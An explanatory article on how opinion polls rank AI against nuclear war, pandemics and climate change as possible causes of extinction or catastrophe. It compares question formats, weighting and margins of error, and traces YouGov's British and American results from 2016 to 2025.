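# How the public ranks AI against nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as catastrophic threats

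## What a threat-ranking survey asks and how answers become a ranking

A threat-ranking survey is an opinion poll in which people compare several dangers as possible causes of human extinction, a global catastrophe or serious harm to their own country. Most lists include nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and pollsters have been adding artificial intelligence (AI) since 2016. Researchers rank the dangers either by the share of people who choose each one or by how highly people rate it. The ranking describes what the public believes and can't be used to judge how large the dangers are.

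Two polls can produce very different figures without contradicting each other. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The same month, Rethink Priorities (2023), a non-profit think tank, estimated that 4% of American adults would pick AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Someone who is concerned that AI will end the human race, but thinks nuclear war is more likely to, counts toward the 46% but not the 4%. To compare polls like these, a reader has to know what outcome the pollsters asked about, how far ahead respondents had to look, which threats they could choose from and what kind of answer they could give.

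### The outcome, the time horizon and the list

Most of the pollsters ask about human extinction. A person can expect a pandemic to kill hundreds of millions and still doubt that it would kill everyone. The Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security, asked about a milder outcome for its *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026). With the consultancy Kekst CNC, it polled 11,099 people in eleven countries about 32 risks, asking how great a risk each one posed to "your country". A respondent could rate AI highly on that question because of jobs or elections, without thinking of extinction.

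Answers also depend on the time horizon. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 18% of Americans thought the end of the human race was at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 51% thought so for the next thousand. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of American adults considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. Many pollsters name no period, so one respondent may be thinking about the next decade and another about the distant future. A longer period should move rare events such as asteroid strikes up the ranking, so the choice of period could change the order of the threats as well as the general level of worry.

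Surveys differ in how many threats they list and how finely they divide them. Rethink Priorities named five threats. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 American adult citizens, listed eleven, including the bees dying out and a zombie apocalypse, along with "other" and "don't know". Fifth place is therefore last on the shorter list but near the middle of the longer one. Splitting one danger in two can also push everything below it down a place. For example, the nine causes in YouGov's 2023 poll include both nuclear weapons and world war, and anyone afraid of a nuclear world war has reason to rate both highly.

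### Four answer formats

A single-choice question lets respondents pick only the most likely cause. The shares add up to 100%, so a threat can gain only when another loses, and second choices aren't recorded. In a comment under Rethink Priorities' report, a co-author pointed out that AI might be many people's second choice, in which case it could rank much higher if respondents rated every threat.

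A three-choice question, which YouGov has used repeatedly in Britain and the United States, lets respondents pick up to three causes from a list. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, the shares for all the causes, including "other", add up to 208%. One respondent in ten answered "don't know", so the remaining 90% made about 2.3 choices each. Many people therefore could have added AI without dropping another cause but didn't, so competition from nuclear war and climate change cannot fully explain AI's modest share.

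With a rating question, people judge each threat separately, so they can give several the same rating. In April 2023, YouGov found that one in ten Americans was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction, while 17% were not that concerned about any. The weak point of this format is the scale. Rethink Priorities noted that respondents can take "concerned" to mean that the outcome is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. Asking about likelihood instead removes some of this ambiguity and may produce a different ranking.

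A survey can also combine several ratings into one score. For each risk, the Munich Security Conference averages the answers to each of five questions: how great the risk is overall, how much damage it would do, whether it is growing, how soon it will arrive and how prepared the country is. Each average runs from 0 to 10, with preparedness reversed so that being less prepared raises the score. The conference then adds the five averages and rescales the total to run from 0 to 100. Because timing counts, a danger that people consider devastating but far off could rank below a lesser one that they expect next year.

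The remaining format is the unprompted question, which gives respondents no list of threats. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked people in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* continues a series of American surveys with a nearly identical question. The Observatory, an organisation concerned with public awareness of extinction risk from AI, counts respondents as aware if AI is among their three answers. It reports only the share who name AI, so its series can show whether that share is growing but not how AI ranks against other threats.

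How researchers sort these written answers affects the result. The Existential Risk Observatory counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". Elsey and Moss counted robots and AI together and had a separate category for technology in general, where they would probably have put an answer such as "computers". They say the format's main strength is that it shows what comes to mind spontaneously, without letting respondents tick a danger they had never heard of. The drawback, they say, is that it misses dangers people would call likely if asked about them directly.

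### Share, place and distance

Three numbers describe where AI stands in a ranking. Its share is the percentage of respondents who choose or name it. Its place is its position in the order, which can be interpreted only if the number of threats listed is known. Its distance is the gap in percentage points between AI and the leading threat.

A threat's share, its rank and its distance from the leader can change independently. In August 2025 YouGov found AI at 16%, fifth of eleven named threats, with nuclear war first at 55%. In YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), a late September poll with the same three-choice question, AI had fallen to 12% and seventh of eleven. Nuclear war had also fallen, to 51%, so AI trailed it by 39 points in both polls. A threat's share can also rise without changing its rank. Asteroids were fourth in August with 22%, so AI could have gained five points and still ranked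 fifth.

A threat can also fall further behind another when its own share barely changes. In January 2022, according to YouGov's *Nuclear fears rise among extinction worries*, 43% of Britons put nuclear war among the most likely causes of extinction and 42% put climate change there. After Russia invaded Ukraine, nuclear war rose to 61%. Climate change was still second, at 41%, but the gap had grown from one point to 20.

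### Panels, weighting and margin of error

Nearly all the threat rankings come from opt-in panels, which are pools of people who signed up to take online surveys. YouGov runs its own panel, while Rethink Priorities and the Existential Risk Observatory have recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, as when a pollster dials telephone numbers at random. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, report that only 18% of 112 surveys on AI used a probability sample, while 43% recruited people online without trying to match the sample to the population.

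The usual remedy is weighting, or counting some respondents more than others. If graduates make up half of a sample but a third of the population, each graduate counts as two thirds of a person. YouGov weighted its August 2025 poll by age, education, race, past vote and several other characteristics. The weights ran from 0.052 to 5.115, so one respondent could count almost a hundred times as much as another. Rethink Priorities instead used a statistical model to estimate how answers varied with age, education, party and other traits, then predicted how a population with the right mix of those traits would answer.

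Weighting cannot correct for traits that the pollster did not measure. People who join survey panels may differ from their neighbours of the same age and education, for instance by spending more time online. Rethink Priorities tested this by also weighting for internet use, and the estimates barely changed. If anything, people who rarely used the internet tended to be more concerned about AI. The test could not include the roughly 7% of American adults who never go online.

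Even a perfectly drawn sample differs from the population by chance, and the margin of error expresses how much. If a pollster drew many random samples of the same size, about 95 in 100 would give a share within the margin of the true one. For AI's 16% among 1,128 people, the simple formula gives

1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 1,128) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted people can swing it. A standard correction multiplies the margin by the square root of one plus the squared standard deviation of the weights. YouGov gives that standard deviation as 0.851, so the multiplier is about 1.31 and the margin grows to 2.8 points. AI's true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about 13% to 19%. (The ±3.8 points that YouGov publishes for the whole poll applies to a share of 50%, where the margin is widest.)

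An extreme seismic event, such as a volcano or tsunami, came one point behind AI in that poll, at 15%. The margin of error on the gap between two threats is wider than the margin on either one, and here it is roughly 4 points, depending on how many people chose both. A one-point lead is therefore too small to show which threat ranks higher, and rounding alone could account for most of it. The order did change in YouGov's September poll of 1,101 respondents, where the seismic event, still at 15%, and a religious apocalypse, at 14%, both ranked ahead of AI.

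AI's four-point drop between the two polls is near the limit of what chance could produce. The context of the question had also changed. In the published order, the September respondents answered ten questions about God, the Bible, the Rapture and the end of the world before reaching the list of extinction threats, which may have nudged some of them towards the religious apocalypse.

The Existential Risk Observatory surveys about 300 people at a time, which nearly doubles the margin of error for a given share, and it describes its own method as rough. All these calculations treat an opt-in sample as random, so they leave out any error from who chose to join the panel. The size of the margin doesn't show whether that error is present. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), which used a probability panel of 1,330 American adults, has a margin of ±3.5 points, close to the ±3.8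 for YouGov's opt-in sample.

### Ranking threats, rating one threat and naming a problem

Many of the best-known figures on public fear of AI come from single-threat questions, which concern AI alone. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This figure can't show where AI ranks among threats, because Quinnipiac did not report a matching figure for nuclear war or pandemics. But a poll about AI alone can ask in more detail what people fear. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. Both groups would have to tick the same item on YouGov's list, "Robots / artificial intelligence".

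Questions about political priorities measure concern about the country's present troubles rather than catastrophic threats. For Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,200 American adults in July 2026 and asked: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answered in their own words. The most common answer was the government and poor leadership, at 28%. Immigration had 12%, the environment and climate change together had 1%, and the advancement of computers and technology had less than half a percent. People name climate change far more often when asked about causes of extinction, so a near-zero result here is weak evidence that they dismiss a danger.

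Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey that put both kinds of question to the same 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not list AI. Jain suggests that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. That is plausible, but the results don't show that these voters "don't care". Respondents could list only two issues, so a voter who chose, say, prices and healthcare may still care a good deal about AI.

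## Americans' ratings of fifteen global risks in 2018

In June 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had American adults rate the likelihood and impact of fifteen global risks, including harm from AI. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reported that AI tied for last on likelihood and came fourteenth on impact. AI also rated low in Britain in 2016, when 5% of people put it among the most likely causes of human extinction.

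YouGov interviewed 2,387 people between 6 and 14 June and kept the 2,000 who together best matched the adult population on gender, age, race and education. It then weighted their responses by those traits, region and 2016 presidential vote. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, so they could not pick the method that gave the most striking result. Even so, they call their findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

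### The question and its two scales

Zhang and Dafoe took their list from the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2018* and simplified the wording. They told respondents that a global risk is an uncertain event or condition that could have a "significant negative impact" on at least a tenth of the world's population. Each respondent then saw five of the fifteen risks, chosen at random and shown one at a time. If every risk had been equally likely to appear, about 667 people would have rated each one. Instead, 573 rated AI, the fewest for any risk, and 1,073 rated food crises, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The imbalance makes AI's averages a little less precise but shouldn't bias them, as long as the respondents who saw AI were still chosen at random.

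The questionnaire, reprinted in Zhang and Dafoe's *Appendix B*, defines the harmful consequences of AI as "intended or unintended consequences of artificial intelligence" that cause "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment". This covers both deliberate misuse and accidents, and people worried about mass unemployment could rate the risk as highly as people worried about killer robots. The definition for synthetic biology is almost identical, which makes those two risks easy to compare.

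Comparisons with the other risks are less exact because the definitions differ. Those of weapons of mass destruction, infectious disease and natural disasters mention large numbers of deaths or widespread deaths, while the AI definition mentions only harm. The climate item is about governments and businesses failing to pass effective measures, and extreme weather is a separate risk. A respondent who feared floods and heatwaves but doubted that new laws would prevent them could reasonably rate extreme weather high and the policy failure low.

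Respondents also had to rely on their own idea of AI, because Zhang and Dafoe did not define the term until later in the survey. They asked roughly a quarter of the sample which technologies use AI. Of that group, 64% chose social robots and 56% chose driverless cars, but only 36% chose Google Search.

For each risk, respondents answered two questions. The first was how likely it was to happen somewhere in the world within ten years. They chose one of seven bands, and Zhang and Dafoe converted each band to a single percentage:

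| Answer | Counted as |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely (less than 5%) | 2.5% |
| Unlikely (5–20%) | 12.5% |
| Somewhat unlikely (20–40%) | 30% |
| Equally likely as unlikely (40–60%) | 50% |
| Somewhat likely (60–80%) | 70% |
| Likely (80–95%) | 87.5% |
| Very likely (more than 95%) | 97.5% |

The second question was how large the negative impact would be "for several countries or industries" if the risk happened. The answer choices were minimal (0), minor (1), moderate (2), severe (3) and catastrophic (4).

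### AI's place on each scale

Zhang and Dafoe's *Appendix C* gives the averages for all fifteen risks. These are the figures for AI and five others:

| Risk | Likelihood | Place (of 15) | Impact (0–4) | Place (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 1st | 2.87 | 3rd |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2nd | 2.85 | 4th |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | joint 7th | 2.25 | 15th |
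| Infectious disease | 50% | 12th | 2.69 | 7th |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 13th | 3.04 | 1st |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | joint 14th | 2.29 | 14th |

AI ranked almost the same on likelihood and impact, but the gaps between it and the other threats differed. On likelihood, it was only four points behind weapons of mass destruction and five behind infectious disease. With samples this small, the margin of error on the gap between AI and weapons of mass destruction is about 3.5 points even before any allowance for weighting, so AI's last place on likelihood is uncertain. On impact, weapons of mass destruction led AI by three quarters of a point on a four-point scale, far more than chance could explain.

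Respondents rated a failure to address climate change as 11 points more likely than harm from AI, but gave it a slightly lower impact. The 0.04-point difference in impact is well within the margin of error, and Zhang and Dafoe treat the two risks as equally damaging. AI and synthetic biology tied for the lowest likelihood, though respondents rated synthetic biology's impact slightly higher than AI's, at 2.33.

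People were also divided about AI, which the averages don't show. About 22% thought that its impact would be minimal or minor, and 15% thought it would be catastrophic. For weapons of mass destruction, those shares were 7% and 38%. AI ranks twelfth by the share of people who answered "catastrophic", almost level with conflict between major countries, which scored much higher on average. It also ranks twelfth by the share who thought it more than 95% likely, ahead of infectious disease and weapons of mass destruction. A minority was already quite alarmed about AI in 2018, but the people who dismissed it pulled the average down.

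For AI, 9% of respondents answered "don't know" on likelihood and 15% on impact, compared with 5% and 7% for natural disasters. Zhang and Dafoe replaced these answers with an overall average, apparently taken across all the risks, which raised AI's scores slightly. Among people who gave an answer, AI's likelihood was about 44% and its impact 2.23, which leaves its rank unchanged on both scales.

### Multiplying likelihood by impact

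A rough way to combine the two scales is to multiply them, as an insurer multiplies the chance of a loss by its size. For AI and for weapons of mass destruction this gives

0.45 × 2.29 ≈ 1.03 and 0.49 × 3.04 ≈ 1.49.

On this measure, the expected harm from weapons of mass destruction is about 45% greater than from AI, mostly because of the difference in impact. AI ranks last of the fifteen, just behind synthetic biology at 1.05. Natural disasters rank first, at 1.98, because people thought them much more likely than weapons of mass destruction.

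Multiplying likelihood by impact treats a catastrophe as twice as bad as a moderate harm and four times as bad as a minor one. A one-in-four chance of catastrophe (0.25 × 4) then counts the same as a certain minor harm (1 × 1). Few people would consider these equal if "catastrophic" meant hundreds of millions of deaths. Giving catastrophes more weight would raise the relative scores of the threats that many people called catastrophic, most of all weapons of mass destruction.

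Multiplying averages also ignores which answers came from the same person. Suppose one respondent thinks harm from AI is 87.5% likely and would be catastrophic (4), while another thinks it is 12.5% likely and would be minimal (0). Multiplying each person's likelihood by their impact score gives 3.5 and 0, which average 1.75. Multiplying their average likelihood of 50% by their average impact of 2 gives only 1. If the people who thought AI likely to cause harm also expected the worst harm, 1.03 is too low. Zhang and Dafoe have published the individual answers, which would show whether this is the case.

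Zhang and Dafoe also note that people may already have given lower impact ratings to risks they thought unlikely. In another part of the survey, respondents rated how important it was for governments and companies to manage various problems with AI. A critical system failure that could kill at least a tenth of humanity scored 2.47 out of 3, below the 2.55 for AI making decisions against its users' values, "such as physically harming people". Zhang and Dafoe infer that respondents were taking probability into account, and think they may have done the same when rating impact. If so, multiplying an improbable threat's impact rating by its likelihood counts its improbability against it twice.

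### What the ratings can and cannot show

Giving each respondent a random subset of the risks let Zhang and Dafoe cover all fifteen without asking anyone thirty questions, and the definitions gave people at least a rough common idea of each risk. People rated weapons of mass destruction near the bottom for likelihood but at the top for impact, a difference that a single question about "concern" would have obscured. The risk questions came at the start of the survey, so the later questions about AI could not have influenced the answers.

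The likelihood ratings are a better guide to how people ranked the risks than to how probable they thought each one was. Added together, the fifteen averages imply that about eight of these global disasters would happen within ten years. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may think the world is in a worse state than it is, or may have tended to choose the middle of the scale, the 40–60% band, which was the most common answer for AI. The 45% average for AI is therefore poor evidence that Americans saw an almost even chance of an AI disaster by 2028.

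The survey did not measure how many people feared extinction. Something can badly affect a tenth of the world without killing anyone, and even the top impact rating referred only to several countries or industries. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that AI may have ranked low because Americans did not see it as a serious global risk, or because they expected the danger to come after the survey's ten-year limit.

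Other answers in the survey give some support to the second explanation. Zhang and Dafoe asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical person. 12% of respondents expected its long-run effect on humanity to be extremely bad, possibly to the point of extinction, and another 22% expected it to be bad on balance. But the median respondent gave such machines a 54% chance of arriving within ten years, so the delay would have to come between their arrival and the harm.

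Zhang and Dafoe also calculate that if only high-level machine intelligence could cause a global catastrophe, a 45% risk of harm and a 54% chance of the technology being developed would imply a risk of roughly 80% once it existed. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that only a third of respondents expected it to be harmful at all. It seems more likely that many people were rating the harm from ordinary AI or did not mean 45% literally.

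Zhang and Dafoe describe AI's low place as a gap between the public and experts, but their closest direct comparison does not show one. The World Economic Forum had asked nearly 1,000 experts about the adverse consequences of new technology, a single item that combined AI, geo-engineering and synthetic biology. Like the public, those experts considered it less likely and less damaging than other risks. The two groups disagreed more clearly about climate change, which the public rated lower than the experts did for both likelihood and impact.

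The survey provides little evidence about trade-offs, because no respondent had to choose between AI and another threat. If respondents were equally likely to see each risk, only about 190 of the 2,000 would have rated both AI and weapons of mass destruction, so the ranking mostly compares the answers of different people.

### Whether anyone has repeated the question

No repeat of the fifteen-risk question appears to have been published. The closest is a 2023 survey reported in *Preliminary Survey Results*, by Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, including Zhang and Dafoe. YouGov questioned 4,000 Americans in January and February of that year, including 775 who had taken part in 2018. The preliminary results cover only whether AI "requires careful management". Agreement rose from 83% to 91%, and the share who totally agreed rose from 52% to 71%. Because the question was about AI alone, the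 results don't show whether AI had moved up the ranking of risks.

*What Does the Public Think About AI?*, the 2025 review by Dreksler and colleagues, lists the lack of high-quality tracking studies as a critical gap in the field. Some later researchers have kept the likelihood and impact scales but asked only about AI. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), registered American voters and AI experts rated 18 AI scenarios on both scales. The voters thought the risks were more likely than the experts did, and were especially worried about misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons.

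## YouGov's three-choice question on human extinction, 2016 to 2025

Zhang and Dafoe asked their question only once, but YouGov has repeated its three-choice question several times since 2016, mostly in Britain, so its results can show whether AI's share and rank are changing. The share of Britons who chose AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in early 2022 and 17% in mid-2023. Nuclear war ranked first every time, and AI probably ranked only sixth even in mid-2023.

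### The wording and the list

YouGov shows people a list of threats and asks which, "if any", are "the most likely to cause human extinction". They can select up to three. The January 2022 tables (YouGov, 2022) list ten threats: nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic, a meteor or asteroid, an extreme seismic event, the bees dying out, a solar flare, a religious apocalypse, "Robots / artificial intelligence" and an alien invasion. Respondents could also answer "other" or "don't know". In 2016, 2023 and 2025, YouGov also included a zombie apocalypse as an eleventh threat. Only 2% or 3% of people chose it in the polls with a published figure, so including it makes little difference to the other shares.

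YouGov used the label "Robots / artificial intelligence" from the start, so a change of wording can't explain the rise in AI's share. But people may have come to understand the label differently. Christian Today's *Why A Zombie Invasion Is More Likely Than A Religious Apocalypse* described the 5% who chose it in 2016 as expecting a "robot uprising", and by 2023 many respondents would have been thinking of chatbots. Some dangers from AI also fit under other options. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could reasonably choose "a pandemic".

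Respondents can choose a threat without expecting it to happen. YouGov's question doesn't specify a time period, and in January 2022, 79% of Britons thought an extinction event in their lifetime was unlikely, while 23% thought humans would never die out. The published tables have no row for "none of these", so this 23% apparently had to pick a cause or answer "other" or "don't know".

Respondents can choose up to three threats and don't rank them, so the answers don't show which threat each person thought most likely. Curtis (2016), in *Brits agree with Donald Trump*, nevertheless wrote that 38% of Britons believed nuclear warfare would be "the most likely cause of human extinction". That figure is the share who included nuclear warfare among their choices.

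### AI's share and place in Britain

YouGov has published AI's share for four British waves:

| Fieldwork | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic | AI | AI's place | Gap between nuclear war and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 38% | 31% | 27% | 5% | eighth or ninth of eleven | 33 points |
| January 2022 | 43% | 42% | 30% | 7% | joint seventh of ten | 36 points |
| February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine | 61% | 41% | about 30% | 7% | about seventh of ten | 54 points |
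| 31 May–1 June 2023 | 55% | 38% | 29% | 17% | probably sixth of eleven | 38 points |

AI's exact rank is certain only for January 2022, when it tied with a solar flare. In 2016, at least seven threats ranked above it: nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and a meteor strike (the four that Curtis reported), then a seismic event, the loss of bees and a solar flare. The religious apocalypse could have ranked just above or just below AI that year.

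For mid-2023, YouGov (2023) reported shares only for AI and the three leading threats, but noted that only AI had risen since February 2022. The bees had been at 16% in January 2022, so AI, at 17%, had almost certainly passed them. The seismic event had been at 23% and the asteroid at 25%, so they would have had to lose about seven and nine points to fall below AI. That is possible, but nuclear war fell by less. AI therefore ranked fourth at best, and most likely sixth.

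A gain of ten points moved AI up only about one place because the threats above it were so far ahead. AI's share more than tripled between 2016 and 2023, but nuclear war's share rose by 17 points, which widened the gap between them from 33 points to 38.

The share choosing climate change rose 11 points between 2016 and January 2022, the largest change for any option. The share choosing a pandemic rose only from 27% to 30% despite two years of alarming news about COVID-19, and YouGov notes that this increase is within the margin of error. Seeing humanity survive COVID-19 may have made a pandemic seem a less plausible cause of extinction. However, only 19% told YouGov that the response to COVID-19 had made them more confident that humanity would survive such a threat, while 25% said it had made them less confident.

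### How the invasion of Ukraine changed the answers

News of a war had a much larger effect. YouGov ran the January 2022 poll from the 21st to the 23rd, when Russia already seemed poised to invade Ukraine, and repeated the question soon after the invasion. The share choosing nuclear war rose 18 points in about five weeks. If the second sample was about as large as the first, the margin of error on that change is between 3 and 4 points.

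According to YouGov, the shares for all the other causes were "effectively unchanged" after the invasion, and AI stayed at 7%. Nuclear war's share could rise without the others falling because people who named a cause in January had used only about 2.4 of their three choices on average. On balance, people added nuclear war to their answers instead of swapping it for another cause.

Fifteen months later, the share choosing nuclear war had fallen only to 55%, still 12 points above its level before the invasion. *Likelihood of various human extinction events* (Field, 2025) records another British wave, with 2,225 adults, on 20 and 21 January 2025. Shawcroft, in *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*, reports that about two thirds of those respondents chose nuclear war, which would be the highest share in the British series. Shawcroft is vice-chair of the London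 branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, writes as a campaigner, and gives no figure for AI. Shawcroft also reports that Londoners were almost as likely to choose climate change as nuclear war, and that voters for the right-wing party Reform UK chose an asteroid strike more often than climate change.

### The jump from 7% to 17%

Chance cannot explain the rise in AI's share between 2022 and 2023. YouGov questioned 1,747 adults in January 2022, when AI stood at 7%, and 2,076 in mid-2023. The margin of error on the difference between two separate polls combines the uncertainty in both:

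1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 1,747 + 0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 2,076) ≈ 0.020,

or 2 points. If weighting had the same effect as in YouGov's August 2025 poll in the United States, the margin would be about 2.6 points. Rounding could also take up to a point off the change. That still leaves a rise of at least six points.

The earlier rise, from 5% to 7%, is much less certain. *Anticipated timing of human extinction and its likely causes* (Field, 2016) reports that the first wave surveyed 1,581 adults. Using that sample size, the same formula gives a margin of 1.6 points, or about 2.1 with the same allowance for weighting. AI's share may not have changed at all in those five and a half years.

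Any bias in who joins YouGov's panel affects a trend less than a single result. If the panel has too many people who follow technology news, for example, it will tend to overstate AI's share in every wave, and much of that error will cancel out when one wave is subtracted from another. The panel's makeup would have to change to produce a false rise, and a change that added ten points to AI but nothing to any other threat seems unlikely.

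The timing of the 2023 poll makes the cause of the rise harder to identify. YouGov ran it on 31 May and 1 June (Field, 2023, *Likelihood of various human extinction events and the need for government contingency*). The CAIS statement, which set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, had come out on 30 May. Respondents were therefore choosing from a list of extinction threats just after AI had been in the headlines as one of them.

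Some of the ten-point rise may have come from those headlines. The rest could have built up over the previous fifteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. YouGov doesn't appear to have published a wave from between February 2022 and the end of May 2023, so the series can't show how much AI had gained before the statement. The 18-point jump for nuclear war had shrunk by a third by 2023, which suggests that a poll taken just after a shock may overstate the lasting change, though much of the jump may last, at least while the news continues.

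AI had become a more common answer to the question of what would end humanity, but the share of people who expected an extinction event in their lifetime was about the same as a year before, at around one in ten. In a separate YouGov survey from the same period, 52% of Britons said that AI first made them think of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society, while 17% thought first of an apocalypse.

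### Support for government contingency plans

In the British waves from 2016 to 2023, YouGov also asked whether the government should be developing "realistic contingency plans" for each threat. This question is a useful check on the three-choice results because respondents answered it separately for each threat. AI's share in the three-choice question could have grown in 2023 partly because some people stopped choosing nuclear war, freeing a choice for AI, but the answers about plans could not have shifted in this way.

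Support for planning against AI rose even more than AI's share of the three-choice answers:

| Threat | 2016 | January 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 76% | 79% | 88% |
| Pandemic | 73% | 84% | 87% |
| Climate change | 75% | 81% | 82% |
| AI | 27% | 43% | 64% |

(The 2016 figures for the first three threats come from the changes that YouGov reported in 2022, so each could be a point out because of rounding.)

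Support for AI plans rose 16 points between 2016 and 2022, the largest increase for any threat, compared with 11 points for pandemics. This rise is more surprising than the later one because AI's share on the three-choice question hardly moved over the same six years. More Britons came to think AI deserved some preparation before many of them ranked it among the most likely causes of extinction. A survey with only the three-choice question would not have shown this change.

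The invasion of Ukraine again raised only the nuclear figure, with support for nuclear plans going from 79% to 87%. By mid-2023 support for planning in general had also risen slightly, with gains of three to five points since January 2022 for pandemics, asteroids and seismic events. The 21-point gain for AI is far too large for this general rise to explain.

In January 2022, AI ranked eighth of ten on this question, behind a solar flare at 46%. In 2023 it reached 62%, drawing level with seismic events and passing asteroids. AI was joint fifth in 2023 if support for a plan to deal with the bees dying out stayed near its 2022 level of 72%.

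Support for a plan is a weak sign of fear. In January 2022, 72% of Britons wanted the government to prepare for the bees dying out, but only 16% chose this among their likely causes of human extinction. Respondents give up nothing by backing a plan, and 15% wanted one for an alien invasion. YouGov also asked about dealing with "threats", without mentioning extinction, so someone could have wanted a plan for AI because of cyber attacks or lost jobs. People who wanted a plan did not necessarily trust the government to carry it out. In a separate 2023 YouGov study, 68% of Britons had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

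### Britain and eight other countries in August 2025

In August 2025 YouGov asked the three-choice question in Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States. The share choosing AI ranged from 9% to 16% across these countries, and the share choosing nuclear war ranged from 53% to 65%. Nuclear war therefore led AI by at least 37 points in every country.

YouGov reported these results as ranges. No country had a higher share choosing AI than the United States, at 16%. Britain's share was between 9% and 16%, below the 17% of 2023. If it was near 16%, Britons were choosing AI about as often as they did just after the CAIS statement. A share of 14% or less would suggest a real fall, assuming that YouGov again questioned around 2,000 people in Britain. Either way, the British share had not continued to climb, even though people had spent two more years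 using and reading about AI.

At most one person in six put AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, but this didn't come from a favourable view of the technology. Britons were among the most negative about AI in the nine countries, with 38–39% holding an unfavourable opinion and 25% a favourable one. Two thirds of them expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, which put Britain level with Australia as the most pessimistic country on that question.

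### Age and party in the United States

The American part of the August study has the most detailed published results. These are the shares for each threat, with the youngest and oldest age groups and supporters of the two main parties shown separately:

| Threat | All | Under 30 | 65 and over | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 61% | 56% | 56% | 55% |
| Climate change | 34% | 49% | 26% | 56% | 12% |
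| Pandemic | 26% | 20% | 31% | 35% | 19% |
| Meteor or asteroid | 22% | 13% | 24% | 19% | 25% |
| AI | 16% | 21% | 11% | 12% | 18% |
| Extreme seismic event | 15% | 13% | 19% | 14% | 17% |
| Religious apocalypse | 12% | 9% | 9% | 5% | 19% |
| Bees dying out | 11% | 8% | 15% | 11% | 13% |
| Solar flare | 7% | 6% | 7% | 4% | 9% |
| Zombie apocalypse | 3% | 6% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Alien invasion | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 3% |

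AI came third of eleven among people under 30 and seventh among those aged 65 and over. The share choosing AI fell with age, from 21% to 18%, 15% and 11% across the four age groups. AI ranked higher among the young partly because they chose asteroids and pandemics less often than older people did. In 2016, YouGov similarly found that 11% of young Britons chose a meteor strike, compared with 27–32% of the older age groups.

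Similar shares of younger and older Americans felt negative about AI in general, at 40% of those under 30 and 38% of those aged 65 and over. Younger Americans felt better informed, with 80% saying they understood at least a fair amount about what AI is, compared with 48% of the oldest group. Familiarity may therefore be related to the age gap, though these group averages can't show whether the people who felt informed were the ones who chose AI.

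Democrats and Republicans differed most over climate change, which 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans chose. It tied with nuclear war for first place among Democrats and came eighth among Republicans, three places below AI. Republicans chose AI slightly more often than Democrats did, and more of them felt negative about it (43% to 34%). In Britain in January 2022, 10% of Conservative voters and 6% of Labour voters chose AI, while 30% of Conservative voters and 61% of Labour voters chose climate change. Republicans and Conservatives may have chosen AI more often partly because people who don't choose climate change have a choice left for something else.

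The AI figures are uncertain because each group is small. YouGov questioned 293 people under 30 and 216 aged 65 and over, so the ten-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 8 points after allowing for weighting. The six-point gap between the parties has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the parties may not have differed.

Six weeks later, YouGov asked a new sample of Americans the same question, and most of the differences over AI had disappeared:

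| Chose AI | August 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 21% | 11% |
| 30–44 | 18% | 15% |
| 45–64 | 15% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 11% | 9% |
| Democrats | 12% | 9% |
| Independents | 18% | 17% |
| Republicans | 18% | 9% |

Among people under 30, AI dropped from third in August to eighth of eleven in September, when Republicans and Democrats chose it equally often. The party divide on climate change barely moved, with 59% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans choosing it in September, so that divide is clearly real. The age and party gaps over AI in August look at least partly like chance. The more groups a pollster reports, the more likely it is that at least one striking gap will appear by chance. The regional gap is another example, since 25% of people in the Northeast and 11% in the West chose AI in August, but 14% and 13% did in September.

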